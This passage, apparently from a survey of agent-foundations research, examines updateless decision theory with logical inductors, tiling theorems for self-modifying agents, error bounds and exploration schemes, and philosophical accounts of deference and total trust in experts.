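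1. Divide the sentences into small and large. A sentence is small on day n if the market actually prices it. In the standard algorithm, these are the sentences that some trader buys or sells. The rest are large. If the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, changing the prices of large ones can't make the market exploitable.
2. Round the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day. The rounding has to become finer quickly, or traders could profit from it.
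3. Assign probabilities to large sentences of the form "Qₘ = L", which states that L is the market's price list on day m.

Write L(φ) for the price of φ on list L. The new inductor P must satisfy four constraints:

- **Small sentences:** Pₙ(φ) is the rounded value of Qₙ(φ) if φ is small on day n.
- **One later list:** Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = L) = L(φ) for any later day m. If the agent supposes that the market will arrive at a certain list, it adopts the prices on that list.
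- **Several later lists:** If the agent supposes lists for several later days, it adopts the prices for the latest day.
- **Balance:** Pₙ(φ) = sum over all L of Pₙ(Qₙ₊₁ = L) × L(φ). Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose φ is priced at 0.6 today and only two price lists are possible tomorrow. List A prices φ at 0.9 and list B prices it at 0.4. The balance constraint then gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. If A appears, P conditions on the sentence "Qₙ₊₁ = A", and its price for φ rises to 0.9. The price rose in the original market because traders had won and lost money, but in P it rises because P has observed list A. The same two probabilities must satisfy the constraint for every other sentence, so if ψ is priced at 0.2 on list A and 0.7 on list B, it must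 be priced at 0.5 today.

The balance constraint is a version of the earlier theorem of no expected net update, but it holds exactly on every day. P is still a logical inductor because it agrees with Q on small sentences, apart from rounding. The deductive process must eventually release the true sentence about each day's price list, because P has learned it. An updateless agent could use P's probabilities on an early day as its prior and treat each later price list as an observation. This prior has the right form but needn't be good, since its probabilities for small sentences are still the arbitrary prices of an early day.

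The constraints also permit a useless solution in which P gives probability 1 to tomorrow's list being the same as today's. In the example, P would give probability 1 to a list on which φ has price 0.6, and the balance constraint would hold because 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Any actual change in price would then have probability zero under P. This would probably conflict with P's small beliefs, because a logical inductor learns that its prices change. An updateless agent could not use such a prior to choose its responses to anything it might learn, since belief states with probability zero contribute nothing to expected utility.

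Other solutions can be nearly as arbitrary. A price of 0.6 is the average of 0.5 and 0.7, but also of 0.2 and 1. The four constraints don't require the probabilities of the lists to match the inductor's small beliefs about how much its prices will move. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction is incomplete and that large beliefs need further constraints.

Another proposed version, without rounding, replaces the sum with an integral over small regions of similar price lists. The published formula needs to be corrected to divide by the size of each region, because otherwise its right side goes to zero as the regions shrink.

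### Beliefs about the consequences of a policy

An updateless agent with sensible probabilities for belief states still has to estimate what would follow from a policy-point such as "when my price list is L, I pay". That sentence is also large, so the agent has to extend what it knows about the consequences of its behaviour from small sentences to large ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two constraints that might help.

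Real-value coherence requires expectations of different quantities to be consistent, so the expectations of A and B must add up to the expectation of A + B. A logical inductor estimates each quantity from a separate set of threshold prices, so on any given day the three estimates may not add up, and for large sentences this isn't guaranteed even in the limit. In the original mugging, an agent might expect a policy of paying to contribute −$5 through the heads branch and $50 through the tails branch, yet value the whole policy at $20. With real-value coherence, it would have to value the policy at $45.

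Soto proposed universal instantiation, which requires an agent that believes a general statement to believe each instance of it at least as strongly:

P(φ(c)) ≥ P(for all x, φ(x)), even if φ(c) is large.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.95 to the short sentence "for every price list x, if I pay when my list is x, Omega predicts that I do". It must then give at least 0.95 to the instance for its actual list, even if that list contains a million prices.

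This constraint has two limitations. First, if the agent knows that a rule has an exception, the general statement has probability zero, and the constraint no longer restricts any instance. Second, a conditional sentence can be almost certain while the matching conditional probability is zero, as in the five-and-ten example. If the agent thinks there is only a 3% chance that it would pay with list L, then "if I pay, Omega predicts it" has a probability of at least 0.97, whatever the agent expects Omega to do if it pays.

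Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these constraints will make UDT 1.0 work for bounded agents and lead to tiling results that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic". But stricter coherence also makes Theorem 3 harder to apply, because Faith in Joint Argmax is most demanding for agents whose expectations obey the rules of probability exactly.

### The 2023 collaboration and what followed

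Some of these ideas came from Soto and Demski's work in the summer of 2023 during PIBBSS, a research fellowship. With Alex Appel, they wrote the technical report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, and Soto's CV lists new algorithms for such decisions as a result of the project. According to Demski and colleagues, the report's extra rationality conditions were enough to define a version of UDT for logical inductors, but that version was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem. The work was still unpublished in November 2024, when Demski posted *Seeking Collaborators*, but he hoped to base new tiling theorems on it.

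Diffractor tried to help with the project the following winter but, according to *UDT1.01*, "didn't quite succeed". One obstacle was the amount of computation needed to compare whole policies. No algorithm can avoid this computation in every environment, because an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. Diffractor concludes that progress requires restricting the environments an agent might face.

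Diffractor also proposed computing an early self's beliefs about large sentences only when a later self asks for them. This is difficult because a logical inductor's prices all depend on one another, and the market has to make sure that no trader overspends on infinitely many possible bets. Diffractor's solution places sentences in an infinite hotel, with all sentences of length n on floor n.

1. A trader who bets on floor n can look only at prices on that floor and the floors below, on the current day or earlier. To find any price, the market therefore has to solve only finitely many finite problems.
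2. The trader brings money up from the ground floor. On each floor it bets some, leaves some for the next day and takes the rest upstairs, so its budget on every floor is known.
3. When the deductive process releases a sentence, traders who hold shares in it collect their winnings on the ground floor the next day.

In the simplest version, the early self may think about a question for a time proportional to the question's length. If Omega uses the trillionth digit of π as its coin, this is too little time to compute the digit, so the agent still treats it as uncertain and pays. If Omega uses the parity of 206,892,346, the early self can see at once that the number is even, and the agent keeps its money. This gives a natural limit on how much an agent should ignore, but the limit depends on notation. If Omega writes out the digit's position as a long string of ones, the early self has time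 to compute the digit, and the agent refuses to pay.

Diffractor also gives up a single prior. When a choice may affect other branches, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it was in. An agent that learned the digit on day 500 would therefore use its beliefs from day 499, which should be much better than those from day 3. It uses its current beliefs to evaluate ordinary consequences. An early self could still want to commit itself, for example if an opponent can see an early commitment but is too simple to predict the later choice.

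Diffractor admits in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* that the hotel construction was not enough to combine a logical inductor with the planned algorithm. The algorithm was due in the eighth of the series' ten posts, but in December 2025 the series page listed only the first five.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent could revise its prior when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of, instead of building a better prior in advance. Macé and colleagues call this open-minded updatelessness and illustrate it with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will always dare, so daring seems best to her.

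Alice then sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare no matter what. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had from the start, given what it can now conceive of. If that prior gives crazy predictors a probability of one half, the expected utility is −5 for always daring and −1 for swerving when the predictor dares. Alice therefore swerves, and she should do so whenever that probability is above 1/10.

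A normal predictor can exploit this by daring so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 against a predictor who would have swerved if she had ignored the new possibility. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid such exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, because an agent that refuses to reconsider will crash into every crazy predictor it meets.

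Because such an agent could be exploited, it also has a motive to rewrite itself to stop revising its prior. Macé and colleagues think this can happen only if revising takes more computation, if the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to an open-minded agent. They left a rigorous treatment and logical uncertainty to future work.

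In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski applies the idea to ordinary learning. He considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent at time t uses UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. The agent may ignore a fact for a while but eventually takes it into account. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* used a similar delay to choose policies.

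Suppose the delay is ten weeks. If Omega returns every week with the result of the same coin toss, the agent pays ten times, losing $100, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the result is always too recent to count, so the agent keeps paying and gains $45 a week on average.

However, under its original prior, the agent would prefer to pay forever even for the single toss, so it has a reason to remove the delay rule. Demski answers that an agent should not always trust its original prior. He imagines that we know the correct human values and want to build an AI that uses UDT with a human prior, but we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. We would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and then use it, even if a 50–50 mixture of the two recommended something else. People are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they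 endorse.

This explains why we might want an agent to revise its prior, but not why the agent would keep the rule for revising it. Demski asks whether some rich prior could make classic UDT learn in this way without a separate rule. Such a prior would have to limit how much an agent's choices in one branch can affect other branches, and that limit may not hold in the real world.

Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that the hypotheses in a prior could bargain over the agent's policy. A hypothesis that demanded endless sacrifices from the others might then get less than its prior probability would give it. But in a single counterfactual mugging, the branch that pays receives nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree unless the loss is part of a larger bargain. Demski had not worked out that larger bargain in 2024. He returned to open-minded updatelessness in *Geometric UDT*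 (2025), the most recent work on LessWrong's page about the subject.

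## Weakening the assumptions: unreliable self-modification and estimation errors

Theorem 3 assumes that the agent's self-modifications always work and that it values its own later choice as accurately as if it had already made that choice. Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) relaxes the first assumption, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second.

### Rewrites that can fail

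In Theorem 3, an action either forces one particular response with certainty or leaves the agent unchanged. Real actions can fail or have side effects, as when a robot's soldering iron slips or a robot moving a heavy box drops it on its own circuits. *Communication & Trust* therefore has no separate class of self-modifying actions. The agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the computation that produces its choices.

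In counterfactual mugging, an agent with a 1% chance of later refusing Omega by mistake values waiting at $44.55, slightly less than a rewrite that is certain to work. If the rewrite also has a 1% chance of ending in a refusal, both options are worth $44.55, and the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. If the rewrite is riskier, with a 5% chance of refusal, it is worth only $42.75, and the agent strictly prefers to leave itself alone. This strict preference doesn't follow from Theorem 3.

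The paper's other new element is communication. Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, traces the idea to a talk he gave on tiling at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Garrabrant suggested that the theorems would improve if instances of a UDT agent could communicate. In the two-button game, for example, if the first instance can leave a note that it pressed green, the second can read the note and know that pressing green is worth $10, instead of having to guess.

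Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version. He also used the work to test how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help with the details of a theorem.

### Three errors that add up

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated note on a personal website, is very probably by Eduard Kapelko. The site's owner signs as Ed, is studying for a doctorate in mathematics, and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation". Kapelko (2025) used that name in *Cyclic Ablation* for an experiment that tried to remove deception from a small language model. The note cites Demski's manuscript of 16 September 2025.

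The note starts from the proof of Theorem 3, in which three steps require the agent to know something exactly about its later choice. Each step can now have an error:

- ε₁ is the amount by which the agent undervalues "the response that belongs to the best pair", compared with the best pair it can name. Faith in Joint Argmax sets this to zero.
- ε₂ comes from the chance that this response is not the one that looks best by itself. Action Coordination sets it to zero.
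- ε₃ comes from the chance that the later self will not follow its decision rule. Knowledge of Decision Procedure sets it to zero.

Write m for a rewrite available at observation o, and N for the actions that are not self-modifying. The main bound is then:

E(u | π*(o) = m) ≤ max over a in N of E(u | π*(o) = a) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The agent can prefer a rewrite by at most the sum of the three errors.

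The first error is already an amount of utility, but the other two start out as probabilities of a mistake. A short lemma converts them. Let C and C′ be two suppositions that amount to the same thing whenever some statement G is true, and let utility lie between 0 and 1. Then:

E(u | C) ≤ E(u | C′) + P(not G | C) + P(not G | C′).

The cases where G is true contribute equally to both sides, and the rest can shift each expectation by at most the probability that G is false.

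For the second error, C is "I do a now, and later take the response that belongs to the best pair", and C′ is "I do a now, and later take the response that looks best by itself". G is the statement that these two responses are the same. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that they differ under C and a 2% chance under C′, then ε₂ is 0.03. Suppose also that ε₁ is 0.02, and that a 1% risk that the later self will break its rule makes ε₃ 0.01. The total is then 0.06, so when the best ordinary action is worth 0.70, no rewrite can look worth more than 0.76.

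The errors don't compound because the proof uses each assumption once, in sequence. The number of steps stays fixed because the note still assumes Limited Self-Modification, under which a rewrite forces only one response. In Eisenstat's theorem, by contrast, each extra day of lookahead adds more approximate equalities.

This part of the work is sound, and it applies to a single decision as well as to a long series. But the probabilities in the lemma are conditional on an action, which can make them large. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to G and 2% probability to taking some action. If G fails only when the agent takes that action, then it fails in half of those cases. The error bound for that action is then at least 0.5, although the agent is nearly certain of G.

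### Learning by repetition

The bound is useful only if the errors are small. To make ε₁ shrink, *Tiling Without Omniscience* has a BRIA face the same two decisions in every round and learn from the rewards. There are finitely many pairs of actions, and each pair has a fixed true value. The agent's shortfall in a round is V*, the value of the best pair, minus the value of the pair it chose.

The proof resembles the earlier one for lotteries. For every pair, the BRIA has a hypothesis that recommends the pair and promises slightly less than its true value. Tests of the best pair beat that promise on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent's average reward (in the Cesàro sense) must therefore approach V*, although the shortfall may still be large in particular rounds.

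If there is a gap between the best pair and the next best, the fraction of rounds in which the agent makes a mistake also tends to zero. In the two-button game, with $10 counted as a utility of 1, every mistake loses at least 0.5, so if the average shortfall is 0.01, the agent has made mistakes in at most 2% of rounds.

However, this agent chooses both buttons itself, as UDT 1.1 would. Faith in Joint Argmax concerns an agent-moment that must value a choice another moment has not yet made. A BRIA states its estimate together with its choice, when it already knows which pair it is taking. The proof therefore shows that the agent becomes good at choosing pairs. Deriving a small ε₁ from this also requires showing that the earlier moment comes to expect such good choices from the later one. A logical inductor might well learn this from a long record of good choices, but the note treats the two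 quantities as the same.

### What the inductor has to get right

The agent's probabilities must improve as well, because ε₂ and ε₃ depend on them. *Tiling Without Omniscience* defines what the inductor must get right for this to happen as the Minimal Condition for Rationality. The condition covers only statements that bear on the decision, such as which action the agent takes, what reward it receives and which of two pairs is worth more, and only observations that some rewrite connects.

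The condition has two parts. Both refer to sets of rounds that a program can pick out within a given computing budget.

- **Calibration:** Over any infinite set of such rounds, the agent's average probability for an event must approach the frequency with which the event happens.
- **Value tracking:** Over any infinite set of such rounds in which the agent takes a given pair, the average reward must approach that pair's true value.

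A trader argument supports the first part. Suppose that, over a long series of rounds that a trader can recognise, an event happens 10 percentage points more often than the market predicts, and the trader stakes 5% of its wealth on the event each time. The logarithm of its wealth grows by at least 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0025 per bet on average, so after 1,000 bets the trader has at least 12 times its original wealth. This growth can't continue forever if the market is a logical inductor.

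This requires the trader to recognise the right rounds, which may include all rounds in which the agent took a certain pair. The note assumes that a program can do this within the traders' computing budget. But the agent's choices depend on its inductor's prices, and no inductor can run as fast as the traders it resists. A trader that could calculate today's prices in advance could make unlimited money from sentences about those prices. The agent's choices might still be easy to predict even if its prices are hard to predict, for instance if it soon settles on one pair. Eisenstat's theorem gives every trader a list of the agent's past actions to deal with a similar problem.

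Value tracking is a condition on the environment more than on the inductor. However well the agent reasons, the condition rules out an environment where pressing green gives high reward for a thousand rounds and low reward for the next thousand.

The argument that ε₂ and ε₃ vanish has a further gap, because it works only for suppositions whose probability stays above some positive number. The note also has the agent settle on one policy, so the probability of every other action goes to zero. The proof takes the largest error over all ordinary actions, including those the agent has stopped taking. The argument does not show that the error vanishes for those actions, so the earlier difficulty about untaken actions returns. Considering only the action the agent does take may repair the proof.

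Two of the lemmas also rely on real-value coherence and universal instantiation, the extra constraints on an inductor's beliefs about very long sentences. Demski and colleagues only conjectured that some version of these constraints would be enough.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* then argues that the condition is minimal, because without it the agent would come to prefer a rewrite. But the argument for the calibration part shows only that a badly calibrated inductor would lose money to a trader, not that the agent would prefer a rewrite. For example, an agent that values every action at exactly 0.5 is about as badly informed as possible, but it never prefers a rewrite.

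### Independent branches and admissible problems

Even an agent with accurate estimates can choose two responses that don't fit together. The note offers three ways to deal with this. Its own example of the problem has two possible first actions, here called A and B, and two later responses, X and Y:

| | Later response X | Later response Y |
|---|---|---|
| First action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

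A is better than B by 0.1 whatever the later response, and the best pair is A followed by X. Suppose the agent can also make a rewrite that looks like A from outside and forces X. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, this rewrite is worth 0.9. Whether the agent wants it depends on what it expects to do later after each action.

| Chance of X if it takes A | Chance of X if it takes B | Value of A | Value of B | Gain from the rewrite |
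|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first way is to assume that the branches are independent, so that the agent learns nothing about one response by supposing the other. One first action must also be at least as good as the alternatives against every later response, and better against some. The first two rows of the second table meet these conditions. In both, the agent takes A, which makes X the better later response, so the separately chosen responses form the best pair. In the first row the agent still wants the rewrite, because it sees a 40% chance of making the wrong choice, although it will make the right one. This doubt should disappear with experience, moving the agent towards the second row.

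In the third row, the agent believes that taking A would go with Y and taking B with X. It takes B, receives 0.8, and would gain 0.1 from the rewrite. More experience might not help, because an agent that always takes B never finds out what it would do after A.

The note also says that its conditions for this case are weaker than a complete separation of the branches, in which every value is the sum of one number for the first action and another for the later response. This is true, although the note's example doesn't show it, because the beliefs in the example aren't independent. Suppose A were worth 0.9 with X and 0.5 with Y, and B were worth 0.6 with X and 0.4 with Y. A would be the better action with both X and Y, but its advantage would be 0.3 with X and 0.1 with Y. If the values were sums of that kind, the two advantages would be equal.

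The second way drops independence and requires only that the agent's actual first action be the best one against every later response. The note calls a decision problem admissible if it meets this condition. The fourth row meets it, even though the agent's beliefs link the two responses, because the agent takes A and A is best in both columns. The third row fails because the agent takes B. An agent can check this condition from its own estimates, whereas independence is an assumption about the situation it is in. But the theorem covers only admissible problems, and the agent might do better in an inadmissible one.

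Neither way helps with the two-button game, which motivated the coordination assumptions. The better button in that game depends on what the other instance presses, so the game is never admissible.

Both ways also depend on an assumption the note calls Action-Coordination Honesty, which states that the action with the highest true value at the first observation is not a rewrite. This is the conclusion a tiling theorem is supposed to reach. The assumption excludes the third row, where the rewrite is the best option at 0.9. The theorems for these two cases therefore add only that the agent's estimates come to agree with the true values, which already gave it no reason to rewrite itself.

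### Exploring every pair

The third way doesn't need this assumption, or any assumption about which action is best in the table. The agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero. The note calls this a GLIE commitment, after the reinforcement learning term "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

In the two-button game, for example, the agent could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, working through the four pairs in turn. Both instances know the round number, so they can explore together. In the first 10,000 rounds they try each pair 25 times, using 1% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, the share falls to 0.1%. The agent learns that pressing green twice is worth 1, and does so in nearly every other round, even if it initially believed that its other instance would press red. Exploration lowers the average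 payoff by about 0.006 per round over the first 10,000 rounds.

The proof no longer needs the chain of steps from Theorem 3. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a rewrite is worth exactly as much as some ordinary pair of actions, so it is worth at most V*. The average value of the agent's own choices converges to V*. The actual gain from a rewrite is therefore at most the agent's current shortfall from V*, which goes to zero in the Cesàro mean. The agent also never has to test an irreversible rewrite, because it can test the matching pair of ordinary actions instead.

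In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, exploration broke the proof, which required the agent to choose the best option on every turn. The theorem here concerns only the average, so it allows exceptions as long as they become rare. Still, in 25 of the first 10,000 rounds, the schedule has the first instance press green and the second press red, for a reward of zero. If the first instance could force its partner to press green, it would get 1. This gives it a strong reason to rewrite itself in those rounds, and it needs to do so only once.

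The rewards must also be stable, meaning that a pair has the same average value in every set of rounds that a program can pick out in advance, including the exploration rounds. The theorem therefore excludes problems in which an action has different consequences when the agent is exploring than when it acts out of habit, such as Garrabrant's example with a market that predicts the agent's usual choice.

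The commitment also requires the agent to try any pair that would destroy it, leaving no later rounds to average over.

### Whether the agent still needs omniscience

"Omniscience" in the note's title means that an agent must know the value of its own choice before it knows what the choice is. Repetition is a reasonable substitute for this knowledge. Someone who has played the same opening a thousand times can know how well their next move is likely to turn out without having decided on it. But this works only if the agent keeps facing the same problem, with finitely many options and stable rewards.

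When the branches aren't independent, the note's theorem is about an average over infinitely many rounds, so it gives no guarantee to an agent that decides once. The note's conclusion nevertheless says that even a "one-step" agent can be sure of tiling within the admissible set in this case. Only the bound with the three errors applies to a single decision, and nothing ensures that the errors are small at that point.

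The agent's estimate of the rewrite's value is a more serious difficulty. Theorem 3 defines Fine-Grained Fairness in terms of the agent's own expectations, so the agent must value the rewrite as it values the matching pair. For learning agents, *Tiling Without Omniscience* assumes only that the rewrite and the pair have the same true value. It allows the agent's estimates to differ at first and argues that value tracking will bring them together. But value tracking concerns rewards the agent has received, and the agent receives none from a rewrite it never makes.

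Suppose the matching pair yields 0.7 every time and no other pair yields more. The agent learns the value 0.7 for that pair, but it might keep valuing the rewrite at 0.9. It would then prefer the rewrite by 0.2 in every round, and the average would not go to zero. The rewards from the pair can correct the 0.9 estimate only if the agent already believes that the pair and the rewrite are worth the same. All three cases, including the one with full exploration, depend on this belief.

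The proof works if we restore the original assumption about the agent's expectations. The agent must then know in advance what its rewrites are worth relative to ordinary actions, even though a rewrite and a later choice can be evidence for different things, as they were for Alice and her successor.

The note's theorem also doesn't cover the main reason a bounded agent leaves decisions to its later self, which is that the later self will have had more time to compute. The note presents its result as reflectively stable because every quantity in the bound is a price or estimate that the agent already has. The agent decides about a rewrite by comparing two of today's estimates, and it needs no further beliefs about how accurate they are. It also doesn't need a self-trust theorem, because it evaluates both of its responses using prices from the same round. In this setting the trustee has done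 no more thinking than the trustor, which suits an updateless agent with a fixed prior.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) draws a similar line between the general and restricted cases for a different kind of agent, one that approves or rejects proposed changes to its own program. It proves that no procedure that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a proposal whose behaviour depends on the verdict, much as the price of a sentence can depend on itself. If there are only finitely many proposals and the system scores each with a limited test, it can check them all and find those that improve the score. Even then, a series of accepted changes can raise the score while true performance gets worse.

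The agent that explores every pair avoids the problem in the same way, by filling in every cell of a finite table. Its table is safer than a limited test only because the theorem assumes that the observed rewards reveal the true values.

### Successors with their own inductor

*Tiling Without Omniscience* ends with two open questions, the first of which is whether an agent can choose a policy that makes the best problem admissible. If the agent's beliefs link its two responses, it might be able to change that link so that its action becomes the best one against every later response. It would then no longer need a commitment to explore.

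The second question is how an agent should evaluate a successor that has its own inductor. All the theorems use one set of prices to compare a rewrite with leaving the agent alone. This is possible because a rewrite forces one response and leaves the inductor in place. An agent that builds a new program may give it a new inductor, and the successor might have beliefs about all the same decision-relevant statements but price them differently. Suppose the original values a plan at 0.6 and the successor values it at 0.8. The theorems give the original no way to judge whether the successor knows something it doesn't or has made a mistake.

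The note suggests that communication, as in Demski's paper, could help. The original agent could tell its successor which statements matter for the decision and have it commit to the same standards of calibration and value tracking, without predicting what the successor will do. Two inductors that meet those standards will agree in the long run about anything they both observe often enough, but they could still disagree about actions that neither takes.

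## Trust and deference without proof

An agent can't use a self-trust theorem to judge a successor that has a different market. People face a similar problem when they consult an expert, and philosophers have worked out when someone should let another person's probabilities settle a decision. On their account, the person deferring only has to expect to do no better by overruling the expert, whereas a proof-based agent must prove that a successor's actions will be good enough before approving it.

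### Free information and reflection

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that you should expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before choosing as by choosing without it. Suppose a bet costs 0.6 and pays 1 if a certain sentence is true, and you give the sentence a probability of 0.5. Taking the bet would lose 0.1 on average, so you decline and get 0. Now suppose a free test will move your probability to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. You would take the bet after the first result, for an expected gain of 0.3, and decline it after the second, so the test is worth 0.15 to you before you see the result.

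The proof compares sticking to one option whatever the evidence turns out to be with picking the best option for each possible result. The second approach still lets you pick the same option every time, so its expected value can't be lower. The theorem assumes that you update on the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, and that your payoff doesn't depend on what you would have done after a different result. Counterfactual mugging violates the second assumption, which is why an agent can lose there by learning how the coin landed.

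To leave a choice to someone else, you also need a link between your probabilities and theirs. Bas van Fraassen proposed one in 1984 for a person's own future opinions, now known as the reflection principle:

π(A | P(A) = r) = r.

Here π is your present probability and P(A) is the probability you will later give to A. If you learn that you will give A a probability of 0.9 tomorrow, you should give it 0.9 now.

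In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider a version for experts in general, which requires you to adopt an expert's probabilities if you learn all of them. This is impossible if the expert is modest, meaning uncertain what their own probabilities are. Once you learn these probabilities, you are certain of them and the expert is not, so your probabilities about them differ from the expert's. Bounded reasoners are likely to be modest, since even a logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities are only approximately accurate.

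Under a popular repair, when you learn the expert's probabilities, you adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning them too. Dorst and colleagues show that this allows deference to an expert who is always wrong. Suppose exactly one of a and b is true, you consider them equally likely, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 0.2. If you told the expert its own probabilities, it could work out which was true, so the repair allows you to defer to it. But if you let the expert bet without this information, it would pick the wrong one every time. This expert resembles the reasoner in the section on logical inductors that expected its later self to believe the opposite of the truth.

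### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues begin with decisions instead. You value an expert if, for every set of options, you expect at least as much from letting the expert choose as from any option you could choose yourself. The expert chooses by its own probabilities but uses your payoffs. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

E_π is your expectation, and E(X) is the expert's expectation of X, which you may not know yet. In words, if you learned the expert's estimate of X was at least t, your estimate would be at least t. It follows that if you learned the expert's estimate was at most t, yours would be at most t too.

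Their main theorem states that you value an expert if and only if you totally trust them. With two options, A and B, it is easy to prove that total trust implies valuing the expert. Let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The expert chooses A if its estimate of X is above zero, and by total trust you would then also expect A to do at least as well as B. The same holds for B when the expert chooses B. So you can't expect to gain by always taking A or always taking B instead of following the expert. With more options, the proof compares an option with "whatever the expert will choose", which a modest expert may not be able to identify.

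For the other direction, suppose total trust fails for some X and t. Consider a choice between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert takes X whenever its estimate is at least t, but you expect X to be worth less than the sum in those cases, so you would rather take the sum every time than defer to the expert.

Deferring to an expert on the bet from Good's theorem can help or hurt, depending on how well calibrated the expert is. Suppose the expert is equally likely to say 0.9 or 0.1, and will take the bet only after saying 0.9. If the sentence is true in 90% of those cases, deferring gains 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. If it is true in only 55% of them, deferring loses 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.55) = 0.025, and declining the bet would be better.

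The table gives the expected gain from deferring to the expert on bets at three prices. In every cell, the best you could do without the expert is 0, assuming that "0.1" means 0.1.

| How often the sentence is true when the expert says 0.9 | Bet costs 0.5 | Bet costs 0.6 | Bet costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 70% | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| 55% | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.125 |

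In the middle row, the expert is overconfident but still useful for the two cheaper bets. Total trust fails there because it covers every decision, including the bet at 0.8.

The condition has to cover quantities as well as sentences. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to trust an expert's probabilities, including conditional ones. A computer search found a counterexample with three possible states of the world. You give the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert may have any of three sets of probabilities, and the gamble's expected value is positive under each of them, between 0.3 and 6.9. You pass every test of trust about sentences, but you know that the expert will accept a gamble on which you expect a loss.

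Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting this on a single measure isn't enough to justify letting the expert make every decision. In another of their examples, you expect the expert to have a lower squared error than you on every proposition, but when the expert gives a certain sentence probability 0.9, you would give it only 0.8. If you let the expert decide whether to buy a bet on that sentence for 0.85, you should expect to lose.

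### Trust about some questions only

Most experts deserve trust only within their field. *local trust*, a LessWrong post based on the same work, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who always gives the chance of rain as 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Your probability of rain becomes 75% when you learn that she has said at least 75%, but only 70% when you learn that she has said exactly 75%. These numbers are consistent if one in six of her forecasts of at least 75% is 100%, and the 100% forecasts are always right.

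You should still let Alice decide on any bet about rain if you would otherwise have to decide without her forecast. If the bet costs 0.72, she takes it when she says 75% and loses 0.02 on average, but she gains 0.28 when she says 100%. Over all the days she takes the bet, she gains an average of 1/6 × 0.28 − 5/6 × 0.02 = 0.03 per day. You would do even better to hear her forecast and decide for yourself, since you could decline at 75% and average about 0.047 over the same days.

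This trust doesn't extend to every question about Alice. Trusting her only about rain allows you to put the chance of rain at 70% when she says 75%. In that case, you wouldn't want her to take a bet on rain at 0.72 that is cancelled unless she says exactly 75%. When an expert knows her own probabilities, total trust on all questions requires you to agree with her exactly, as the reflection principle does.

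### What limited computation changes

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the same form as total trust. Multiplying the condition for total trust by the probability that the expert's estimate is high enough gives:

E_π(X × 1(E(X) ≥ t)) ≥ t × π(E(X) ≥ t).

The self-trust theorem is about sentences, so it matches only the weaker kind of trust. But the conditional theorem behind it also covers quantities. With Ind(Eₘ(Xₙ) > t) as the weight, it gives:

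Eₙ(Xₙ × Ind(Eₘ(Xₙ) > t)) ≳ t × Eₙ(Ind(Eₘ(Xₙ) > t)).

A logical inductor therefore has an approximate form of total trust in its later self. The threshold is gradual rather than sharp, the shortfall disappears only in the limit, and the quantities must form a sequence that a program can write down quickly.

Self-referring sentences, such as one stating that its own later price will be below 0.5, force a reasoner that can describe the expert's probabilities to give up exactness. Dorst and colleagues avoid such sentences by working with a finite list of possible worlds, and total trust is possible only in models that contain none.

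You trust an expert if there is no decision in which you would expect to gain by overruling them. This definition assumes that you know what the expert would believe in each possible world and can work out the consequences, so a bounded reasoner can't check whether it holds. For a logical inductor, trusting its later judgement means that no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against that judgement.

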